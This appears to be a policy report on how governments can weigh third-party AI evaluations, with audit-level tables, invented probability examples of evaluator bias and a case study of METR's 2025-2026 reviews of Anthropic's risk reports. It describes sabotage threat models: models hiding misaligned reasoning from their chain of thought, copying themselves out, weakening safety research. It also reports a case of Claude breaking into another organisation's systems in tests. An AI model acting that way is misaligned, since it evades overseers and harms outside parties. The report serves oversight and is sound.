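| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography and the absence of entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

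In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. They guessed that, with large investments, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

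The year's events suggest AAL-2 is still hard to reach. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI would be long enough, but an AAL-2 audit also includes interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, records of the company's decisions, and the ability to remove every safeguard from the model. If Apollo's access is as narrow as it has complained, the pilot falls far short of these requirements. SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra look more like AAL-1.

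Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Evaluators like these would gain access and work if developers adopted the higher levels. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates depend on investments that may not happen. Their account of what each level can miss is more useful to an official than the cost estimates or the dates.

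According to Brundage and colleagues, audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppy practice but are less likely to find deliberate deception. If a government suspects that a developer is hiding a training run, no audit that was feasible when they wrote could confirm or rule that out.

As with access, an official has to match the level of an audit to each finding. Someone might take an AAL-1 audit of one system as evidence that the company has no dangerous model in internal use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. In another of their examples, a company changes a filter or gives its model a new tool after the audit, so people are no longer using the system that was audited.

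### An invented example of bias

Probability can show how informative a biased evaluator's report still is. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 20% of new models are dangerous in some specified way. An honest evaluator reports favourably on 90% of the safe models and, because its tests are imperfect, on 20% of the dangerous ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. The evaluator gives favourable reports to 90% of the safe models (720) and 20% of the dangerous ones (40). A model with a favourable report has a 40 in 760 chance of being dangerous, or about 5%. The other 80 safe models and 160 dangerous ones get unfavourable reports, so a model with an unfavourable report has a 160 in 240 chance of being dangerous, or about 67%.

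Now suppose the evaluator wants the developer to invite it back, so it reports half of its unfavourable findings as favourable. This moves 40 safe models and 80 dangerous ones into the favourable group.

| Evaluator and report | Safe models | Dangerous models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, favourable | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| Honest, unfavourable | 80 | 160 | 67% |
| Softens half, favourable | 760 | 120 | 14% |
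| Softens half, unfavourable | 40 | 80 | 67% |

A favourable report from the biased evaluator still lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 14%, but one from an honest evaluator would have lowered it to 5%. The biased evaluator's unfavourable reports are as informative as an honest evaluator's, because it softened the same share of true and false alarms. The unfavourable reports that remain still cover two dangerous models for every safe one. An official who dismisses everything a conflicted evaluator reports would ignore these warnings.

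More reports from similar evaluators help less than one might expect. Suppose three evaluators each soften half of their unfavourable findings, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all three report favourably on a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 6%, slightly higher than after a single favourable report from an honest evaluator. If the three also share a weakness, such as a test that models easily recognise, the second and third reports add even less.

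Weak tests can make a favourable report almost as unreliable as bias does. If an honest evaluator missed half of the dangerous models instead of 20%, a model that received a favourable report would still have a 12% chance of being dangerous. An official who examines an evaluator's finances at length but its methods only briefly could easily miss the larger problem.

The example also shows why higher stakes call for more checking. Suppose the government has its own test, which costs $1 million and would catch 80% of the dangerous models that the evaluator passed. After an honest favourable report, the test has about a 4% chance of catching a danger (5.3% × 80%). Ignoring the cost of false alarms, it is worth running if a missed danger would do more than about $24 million of harm. After a favourable report from the biased evaluator, the chance is about 11%, and the threshold falls to about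 $9 million.

For a moderate danger, then, whether the government runs its own test could depend on how independent the evaluator is. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would be far above both thresholds, so the government should run the test even if it trusts the evaluator completely.

### What silence means

A veto affects the evidence differently from softening. Suppose again that the evaluator is honest, but that the developer blocks half of its unfavourable reports. A favourable report still leaves a 5% chance of danger, because the developer has no reason to block favourable reports.

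The missing reports are the problem. Of the 1,000 models, 120 were evaluated but have no published report, and 80 of those are dangerous. If an official knows that a model was evaluated and sees no report, the chance that the model is dangerous is 67%, the same as after an unfavourable report.

An official can draw that inference only if they know the evaluation took place. Suppose the developer has only half of its models evaluated, chosen without regard to how dangerous they are, and nobody outside knows which. Of the 500 unevaluated models, 100 are dangerous. The developer blocks reports on 60 of the 500 evaluated models, and 40 of those 60 are dangerous. The official sees no report on 560 models, of which 140, or 25%, are dangerous. This is barely worse than the 20% the official started with, so a developer that can keep evaluations secret can block an unfavourable report with almost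 no harm to its reputation.

A government should therefore ask the developer to list every outside evaluation it arranged for a model, including any that ended early or never led to a report. It can also ask the evaluators, although some may need the developer's permission to answer. If a company refuses auditors access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should assume the missing information would have counted against the company.

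### When the assumptions fail

The result that unfavourable reports keep their full weight is the most useful one in the example and also the easiest to get wrong. It holds only if the evaluator softens true and false alarms equally often, and never exaggerates a danger. Here is what happens under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of danger after a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
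|---|---|---|
| Evaluator softens half of all alarms, as before | 14% | 67% |
| It softens three-quarters of false alarms and a quarter of true ones | 9% | 86% |
| It softens a quarter of false alarms and three-quarters of true ones | 18% | 40% |
| It softens nothing, but reports a tenth of its favourable findings as unfavourable | 5% | 52% |
| It softens half of all alarms, and only 2% of models are dangerous | 1% | 14% |
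| It softens half of all alarms, and 50% of models are dangerous | 39% | 89% |

An evaluator might find it easiest to soften borderline results, many of which are false alarms. The remaining warnings would then deserve even more attention. But a developer might instead object most strongly to the serious findings, and the warnings left in the report would be mostly false. An official can look for signs of this by asking the evaluator which findings the developer disputed.

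If an evaluator has a reason to exaggerate problems, because a rival developer has a stake in it or a donor fears AI, its motives need as much scrutiny when a finding is unfavourable as when it is favourable.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability of danger, and officials may disagree about it. For a minor update to a familiar model, 2% might be reasonable, and most unfavourable reports would then be false alarms. For a model with a sudden jump in ability, 50% might be closer, and a favourable report from a biased evaluator would still leave a 39% chance of danger.

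A report can also go unpublished for innocent reasons. If evaluators never got round to publishing a tenth of their favourable reports, a model known to have been evaluated but with no published report would have a 43% chance of being dangerous, instead of 67%. A developer might also invite evaluators mainly for models it expects to pass, and those models would then be safer than average even before the evaluation.

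Nobody knows the real rates for any AI evaluator, and few actual reports are simply favourable or unfavourable. SecureBio's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could provide "substantial uplift to some actors" doesn't specify how many actors or how much help. Officials can use the numerical example to see which facts would change their decision, but they shouldn't present a figure like 14% as an estimate of the risk from a real model.

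### Choosing a degree of reliance

The following table applies to favourable findings. Each row gives the minimum results from the four checks for one degree of reliance. A finding must meet every condition in a row to qualify for it, so excellent access can't make up for a report that the developer wrote itself.

| Most that the finding can support | Payment and ties | Access | Control over publication | Technical evidence |
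|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead to follow up | Any, or unknown | Any, or unknown | Only the developer's summary is available | Few details |
| Corroboration of the government's full test | Strong ties, but disclosed | Enough to run the tests described | The evaluator wrote the report, but the developer had a veto | The report gives the model version, settings and methods |
| Replacement of part of the government's test | Only ties that disclosure or recusal can deal with | Enough to support this particular finding | The evaluator can describe limits, and reports no important omission | The government has the logs, and its re-run of a sample agreed |
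| Replacement of all of the government's test | No fee, other business or unresolved personal tie | As much as the government's own testers would want | The evaluator published freely, or the government has read the unredacted report | The government has re-marked the saved answers, and recent re-runs of the evaluator's similar tests agreed |

Officials should then adjust for the stakes. If missing the danger could kill many people, the government should let the findings replace at most part of its own test, however good the results of the checks. Even the honest evaluator in the example passed 40 dangerous models. For a minor risk, an official might reasonably accept a finding that narrowly misses one of the conditions.

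When a finding is unfavourable, the official can usually ignore the columns on ties and publication, unless someone stood to gain from raising an alarm. Access and technical evidence still matter, because a third of the honest evaluator's alarms were false.

SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra contains findings of both kinds. The virology score of about 61%, far above the expert baseline, was unwelcome for a developer that has to show its model is safe. If the technical details hold up, a government could accept that score and skip its own virology test. The 100% refusal rate is reassuring, so all the columns apply. If OpenAI could have vetoed the report, a government can use the refusal finding only as corroboration, unless SecureBio is free to describe the limits on its work and says that nothing important is missing.

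### What to write in the record

A colleague who reads the file a year later should be able to see what the official relied on and why. GAO's manual requires auditors to document their conclusions about the independence and competence of both the outside firm and its individual staff. When they use internal auditors' work, they must also note how much of it they used, why, and which parts they re-performed. For an AI evaluation, the record should contain:

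- the exact finding, with the model version and safeguards it covers
- the degree of reliance, and which government tests the finding replaces
- the ties of the evaluator and its testers, and what anyone did about them
- any access that the developer refused, and who had final control over the report
- what the government read, re-marked or re-ran, including results that disagreed
- the changes to the model or its safeguards that would end the reliance, and who will watch for them.

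An invented entry might read: "We accept the evaluator's score on protocol design for version 3 and will not repeat that test. The developer paid a fixed fee, about 4% of the evaluator's income. We re-ran 30 of 200 tasks and found five disagreements, three of which made the model look safer. We do not accept the finding on safeguards, because the evaluator had only two days to attack them. Our team will test them in March. This decision lapses if the developer trains the model further."

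The government's public statements need similar care. When a private firm audits a US federal agency, the agency's inspector general often passes on the report with a covering letter. Under GAO's manual, the inspector general should use the letter to disclaim any opinion and should not express agreement with the firm's conclusions. After a light review, the letter shouldn't mention the review at all, in case readers take it as reassurance. After a more thorough one, the inspector general may state that the review found no significant breach of auditing standards. A government evaluator that has only read an outside report could likewise avoid announcing that it has "reviewed" the findings.

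When an auditor uses a specialist's work to reach its own opinion, GAO holds the auditor solely responsible for that opinion, and the auditor doesn't normally mention the specialist in its report. A government that skips a test because of an outside finding is in the same position. It can name the evaluator, but it is still responsible for the mistake if the model turns out to be dangerous.

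## A worked case: METR's assessments of Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

METR examined Anthropic repeatedly while the terms of its access and publication were changing, so its work is a good case for trying out the checks. METR's *Updates* page lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic alone between October 2025 and November 2026, and a long assessment published on 5 November makes eight. The terms mattered most in these:

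| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | What METR disclosed about publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by two of its models | The unredacted report, other internal documents, written answers and interviews | It couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist |
| May 2026 | The section on automated research in the February risk report | The report and additional non-public material | Anthropic asked for no comment on specific redactions, but much of the evidence was non-public |
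| October 2026 | The section on misalignment in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Anthropic had a veto and a redaction right, and used neither |
| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### The 2025 pilot review

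In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". For example, a model might quietly weaken safety research or copy itself outside the company. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

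For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its unredacted report, a critical review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also questioned employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. METR used its own earlier measurements of Claude models, but it mainly reviewed methodology.

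METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. METR still thought this was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable, so an official couldn't apply the conclusion to Anthropic's later models.

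METR compared the public and private versions and judged that the redactions were small and clearly marked and struck a reasonable balance. It said the only redactions that mattered to its conclusions were an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. A government could ask Anthropic for those items and for the answers to METR's checklist, which covered assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on.

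METR raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of the review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. METR explains that Anthropic fixed many of the problems and that some of the remaining issues were new. An official can't determine from the totals alone how many criticisms Anthropic answered and how many METR dropped, but could do so with the earlier draft.

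METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. The review is therefore more useful to a government that trusts Anthropic to be honest but worries about mistakes than to one that suspects concealment.

### Two versions of the same review

METR handled revisions more openly in 2026. In March, it published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), one of the text from 11 February and one of the revised text it received on 3 March. An appendix to each explained how the reviews differed.

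It did the same in May for the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. The fear is that AI could take over AI development, which might make models dangerous faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, citing a survey of its staff about their use of the model.

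METR did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to support that conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, its questions were badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote the updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended that readers use the original. This was helpful because someone who saw only the update might have thought Anthropic's first attempt was sounder than it was.

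Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait three months to see whether anything goes wrong, so METR's agreement would have been little use to it in February.

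Anthropic's argument also relied on internal research tests and monitoring that it hadn't published. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In 2025, METR had judged each marked redaction, but that kind of review doesn't cover evidence that never appeared in the document. An official who sees few redactions in a risk report should still ask what the developer left out altogether.

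### A veto that Anthropic did not use

In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued, among other things, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, present across all of a model's behaviour, was very unlikely. METR's review of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any of it but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions.

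That disclosure removes most of the worry about what might be missing from this review. The reviewers' limited access was a more serious problem, because they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They could have spotted a gap in the argument, but they had no separate evidence that would have exposed an incorrectly reported test result.

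Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. METR had begun the October review under the old terms, and the reviewers expected future work to be done under different ones. An official who had read the announcement could easily but wrongly assume that the October reviewers had employee-like access too.

Evidence that a developer gathers for outsiders can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its earlier search for security incidents had missed some tests with internet access. The missed tests included a fourth case in which Claude had broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as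 serious. Anthropic found the gap before METR asked about it, but an evaluator who had received only the results of the first search would not have known about the fourth case.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment was much more ambitious. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. As usual, METR took no fee. Anthropic gave it free tokens, but these were closer to a test expense than to income because METR used them mostly to analyse the data.

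*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR received more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. It therefore depended on Anthropic's measurements, and a government that wanted to check those scores would have to run some of the benchmarks itself.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access, and the assessment ended two weeks later, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole assessment to that access. Under the new arrangement, six METR employees could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic did keep the right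 to redact.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion about this. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, but a government should ask what it was, because safety research may need more resources if models are improving faster.

METR disclosed that the team member who had been discussing a job with Anthropic received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. This review reduces the risk of bias but can't fully replace recusal, because a reviewer may not notice a question that the team member chose not to ask.

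### What "twice as fast" means

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most, but not all, of the METR team shared this judgement, and METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

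The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An official who quoted only the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would therefore overstate the estimate's precision.

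The measured acceleration depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If Anthropic had been unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. In the invented example, if the normal rate was 13.5 points a year, the same recent progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR also got 1.4 when it included other developers' models in its calculation. It said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

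METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as it was, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI.

The interviews show why this is hard to settle. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in May. A researcher who can prepare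 an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, or may find that the experiment was a bad idea.

News reports omitted some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, included that restriction and noted that nobody knows how well the result applies to more complex work.

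### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR covered every important redaction either in the table or at the relevant point in its text. But some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so an evaluator with the right to describe what was withheld may still be unable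 to do so fully.

Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found a faster way to improve models, publishing it could speed up the whole industry and worsen the danger METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

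According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. In 2025, METR had examined the redactions and judged them reasonable, but an official shouldn't assume that it took the same view a year later, when the redactions were far larger.

The missing evidence matters more here than it would in a simpler test, because another competent reader might have reached a different estimate from the same material. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. In October, Anthropic had said its approach was for evaluators to "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, but three weeks later the public got the conclusions with much less of the evidence than that description suggests.

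### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a separate review of what Anthropic had written in August about automated research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It expressed less certainty in the private version, where its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

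This is why METR thought the August report understated the acceleration. The November estimate alone can't show that it did, because it measures something different from Anthropic's August figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR instead compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period, so other changes, such as hiring, could affect its figure without affecting Anthropic's. An official who wants to judge the August claim needs the private August report more than the November assessment.

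METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in the August report, so anyone comparing its statements over the year has to check which version each one refers to.

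On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public. The threshold is met if the acceleration has happened or is expected, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

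METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Anthropic had its own data. The announcement doesn't confirm that the July models had crossed the threshold, since Anthropic based it on expectations about later models. A government should avoid citing the announcement as proof that METR was right.

### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

In September 2026, SE Gyges questioned whether METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic, given their social ties. METR's later disclosures do not remove those ties, and the job offer adds another. METR has also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One would expect that pressure on an evaluator that has worked with the same developer eight times in about a year.

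METR's record is the best reply to the concern that it only wants to please Anthropic. In May it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it found that Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration. It published both criticisms under its own name. It would hardly have drawn attention to a miscounted survey answer if pleasing Anthropic were its only aim.

A sceptic can also point out that in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR criticised parts of Anthropic's argument and then agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been right each time, but an evaluator that criticised details freely and avoided challenging the company's main conclusion would have left a similar record. Most of the evidence that could distinguish these explanations is not public, so Gyges's objection is strongest for the most heavily redacted material.

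Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside METR's new access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Few people doubt METR's expertise, but nobody outside could repeat most of the November assessment, so METR's independence matters more than it would for a benchmark score that a government could check in a week.

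It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Rapid acceleration is bad news for safety, but it could appeal to prospective investors in Anthropic. METR's estimate also supports the argument Dario Amodei had made in September, that the industry should slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. An unwelcome finding normally needs less scrutiny for bias, but Anthropic may have welcomed this one. Officials should therefore apply the checks on ties and publication to it as strictly as they would to a reassuring finding.

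### What a government could use

The findings deserve different degrees of reliance, and Anthropic could raise several of them by sharing a small amount of material in confidence.

| METR's finding | Use as it stands | What the government would need to see to rely on it further |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low | Corroboration, for those models only | The computing estimate, the differences between the models and the checklist answers |
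| Anthropic's February evidence on automated research was inadequate | Replacement of the government's own critique of the survey | The individual survey answers, to confirm the miscount |
| The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low | Corroboration, but only after release | Anthropic's internal research tests and monitoring data |
| The October conclusions about misalignment | A lead to weak points in Anthropic's argument | The tests and transcripts behind the internal report |
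| Progress on well-specified tasks has sped up | Corroboration, and a reason to start planning | The benchmark scores and the dates when staff got each model |
| The speed-up is about twofold | A lead, quoted with the range of 1.1 to 2.9 | The redacted intermediate measures |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | A lead | The estimates of algorithmic progress, and staffing and compute data |
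| The August report understated the acceleration | A lead strong enough to justify asking for the private version | The private August report |
| The July models posed little catastrophic risk | Corroboration | The private August report and the evidence behind it |

METR's criticism of the February survey gets the highest grade because it depends least on trust. Anyone who knows how surveys work can judge whether the sample was too small or the questions too coarse, and METR had little to gain from inventing a fault. Although Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, it gets one of the lowest grades because the reviewers saw little beyond Anthropic's own account.

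The direction of the acceleration is better supported than its size. Every estimate METR published was above one. A government could reasonably use that to bring forward its own work on automated research or to ask other developers for similar data. It shouldn't write a factor of two into a rule or a forecast until its own analysts have seen the intermediate measures and tried other assumptions. They might well arrive at a different number, since METR's team did not fully agree.

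The private August report is the obvious document for a government to request first, because Anthropic has already shown it to METR and it would let officials check the 1.97 figure and compare Anthropic's public wording with what the company told its evaluator. The redacted evidence from November would be more valuable but more sensitive, because it might help a competitor. A government that wanted it would probably have to send a few technically skilled officials to read it on Anthropic's premises, and publish only whether they agreed with METR.

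## Arrangements that would make the findings safer to rely on

An official can find out how much METR depended on Anthropic by reading METR's work on the company carefully, but reducing that dependence would take different arrangements. The main proposals would reduce or end the developer's control over payment, the choice of evaluator, access or publication. A government that adopted only one of them might gain little, because a developer that no longer pays an evaluator can still refuse to give it access to a model.

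### A common fund

Paying evaluators from a common fund would stop their income from depending on the developer whose model they test. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choosing and paying the evaluators. The proposal is based on TÜV, the German inspection system, which began when businessmen formed an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

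Here is an invented example with four developers:

| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million |
| C | $30 billion | $15 million |
| D | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $100 million |

If contributions were voluntary, A could leave after a harsh report, and the fund would lose half its income. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

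Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have legislators require companies to make the payments in advance. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues would base each company's fee on how much work its models require, using factors such as the number of major changes and the complexity of the assessment. That seems fairer than a levy on spending, since a company with a small budget can still build a dangerous model.

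A fund administrator would divide the money among five accounts. In the example, $65 million might pay for evaluations, $15 million for repeat tests and incident investigations, $10 million for better methods and new evaluators, $3 million for public reporting and $7 million for administration. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. Evaluators would receive their fees as they reached agreed milestones, such as handing over evidence that others can inspect. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

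The industry would still be funding its own inspectors, and might lobby for a smaller levy if it disliked their reports, which could make the administrator cautious. But a company would have to persuade legislators to weaken the whole scheme, which is much harder than quietly not renewing one evaluator's contract. Kalkar and colleagues also want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget, and would exclude both developers and evaluators from the fund's governance. Two of the four co-authors work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could receive money from such a fund.

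### Drawing evaluators by lot

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund does little if developers still choose them, because evaluators would still compete to please developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, although companies could choose whether to pay into it.

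Suppose Developer A needs a biology evaluation of a new model, and six evaluators have the right licence. One of them sells software jointly with A, and another has assessed A two years in a row, so the administrator excludes both. The other four submit plans that describe their questions, methods, staff and price. A committee rejects one plan because it allows only two days for attacking the safeguards. The administrator then picks one of the remaining three at random.

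Each of the three teams has a one-in-three chance of getting the work, whatever it wrote about A last time. A can challenge the winner only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Kalkar and colleagues, who propose most of these steps, would make the final choice by rotation or competition instead of a random draw. A draw is harder to manipulate, but it ignores differences in quality among the plans that pass. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, a government could reasonably prefer the best team to a randomly chosen one.

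### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotating evaluators keeps them from growing too friendly with a developer's staff, but each new team has to learn the company's systems, which could take up much of a short visit. Where there aren't enough people to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings.

A cooling-off period would require evaluators to wait before taking a job at a developer whose model they have evaluated. Bak-Coleman imagines a company offering a tester four times his salary while he is evaluating its model. The tester worries that anything short of a glowing report will cost him the job. The offer would be less tempting if he had to wait a year before accepting it. Charnock and colleagues would apply the wait to jobs at the developer's competitors too, and point out that nuclear power, banking supervision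 and auditing already have such rules.

A wait like this limits people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. A government could reduce these effects by applying the wait only to those who ran the tests or wrote the conclusions, and a common fund could pay part of their salary during it.

### The shortage of evaluators

All these rules reduce the number of eligible auditors, which is already small. The $65 million in the example would pay for 65 audits at $1 million each, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a moderate level of assurance, but there may not be enough skilled people to do them.

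The people in the pool also resemble one another. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and quote a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, that shared ideas about AI risk could create a "monoculture". Bak-Coleman cites Guidelight, whose chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Choosing evaluators by lot removes the developer's influence over the choice, but evaluators with the same training and assumptions would still have the same blind spots.

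The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to introduce assignment gradually, perhaps starting with the most dangerous capabilities. Letting developers keep choosing their evaluators would not avoid the shortage, since they draw on the same small pool. Part of the fund could train new evaluators, and specialists from several organisations could work together under one that takes responsibility. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants each developer to embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. This would make it harder for a developer to drop a critical evaluator unnoticed.

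### Licences and political pressure

Without licences, clients have to judge evaluators for themselves. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A licence would make a public body or an accreditor responsible for judging competence, so a government would no longer depend on the developer's opinion of its own evaluator.

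Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing organisations for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to assess AI tutors wouldn't automatically be qualified to assess cyberattacks. The licensing body would review some evaluations at random, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. If it found an unsupported conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests, some hidden among their ordinary cases so that they couldn't make a special effort for the test. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report from an EU AI Office workshop on similar questions.

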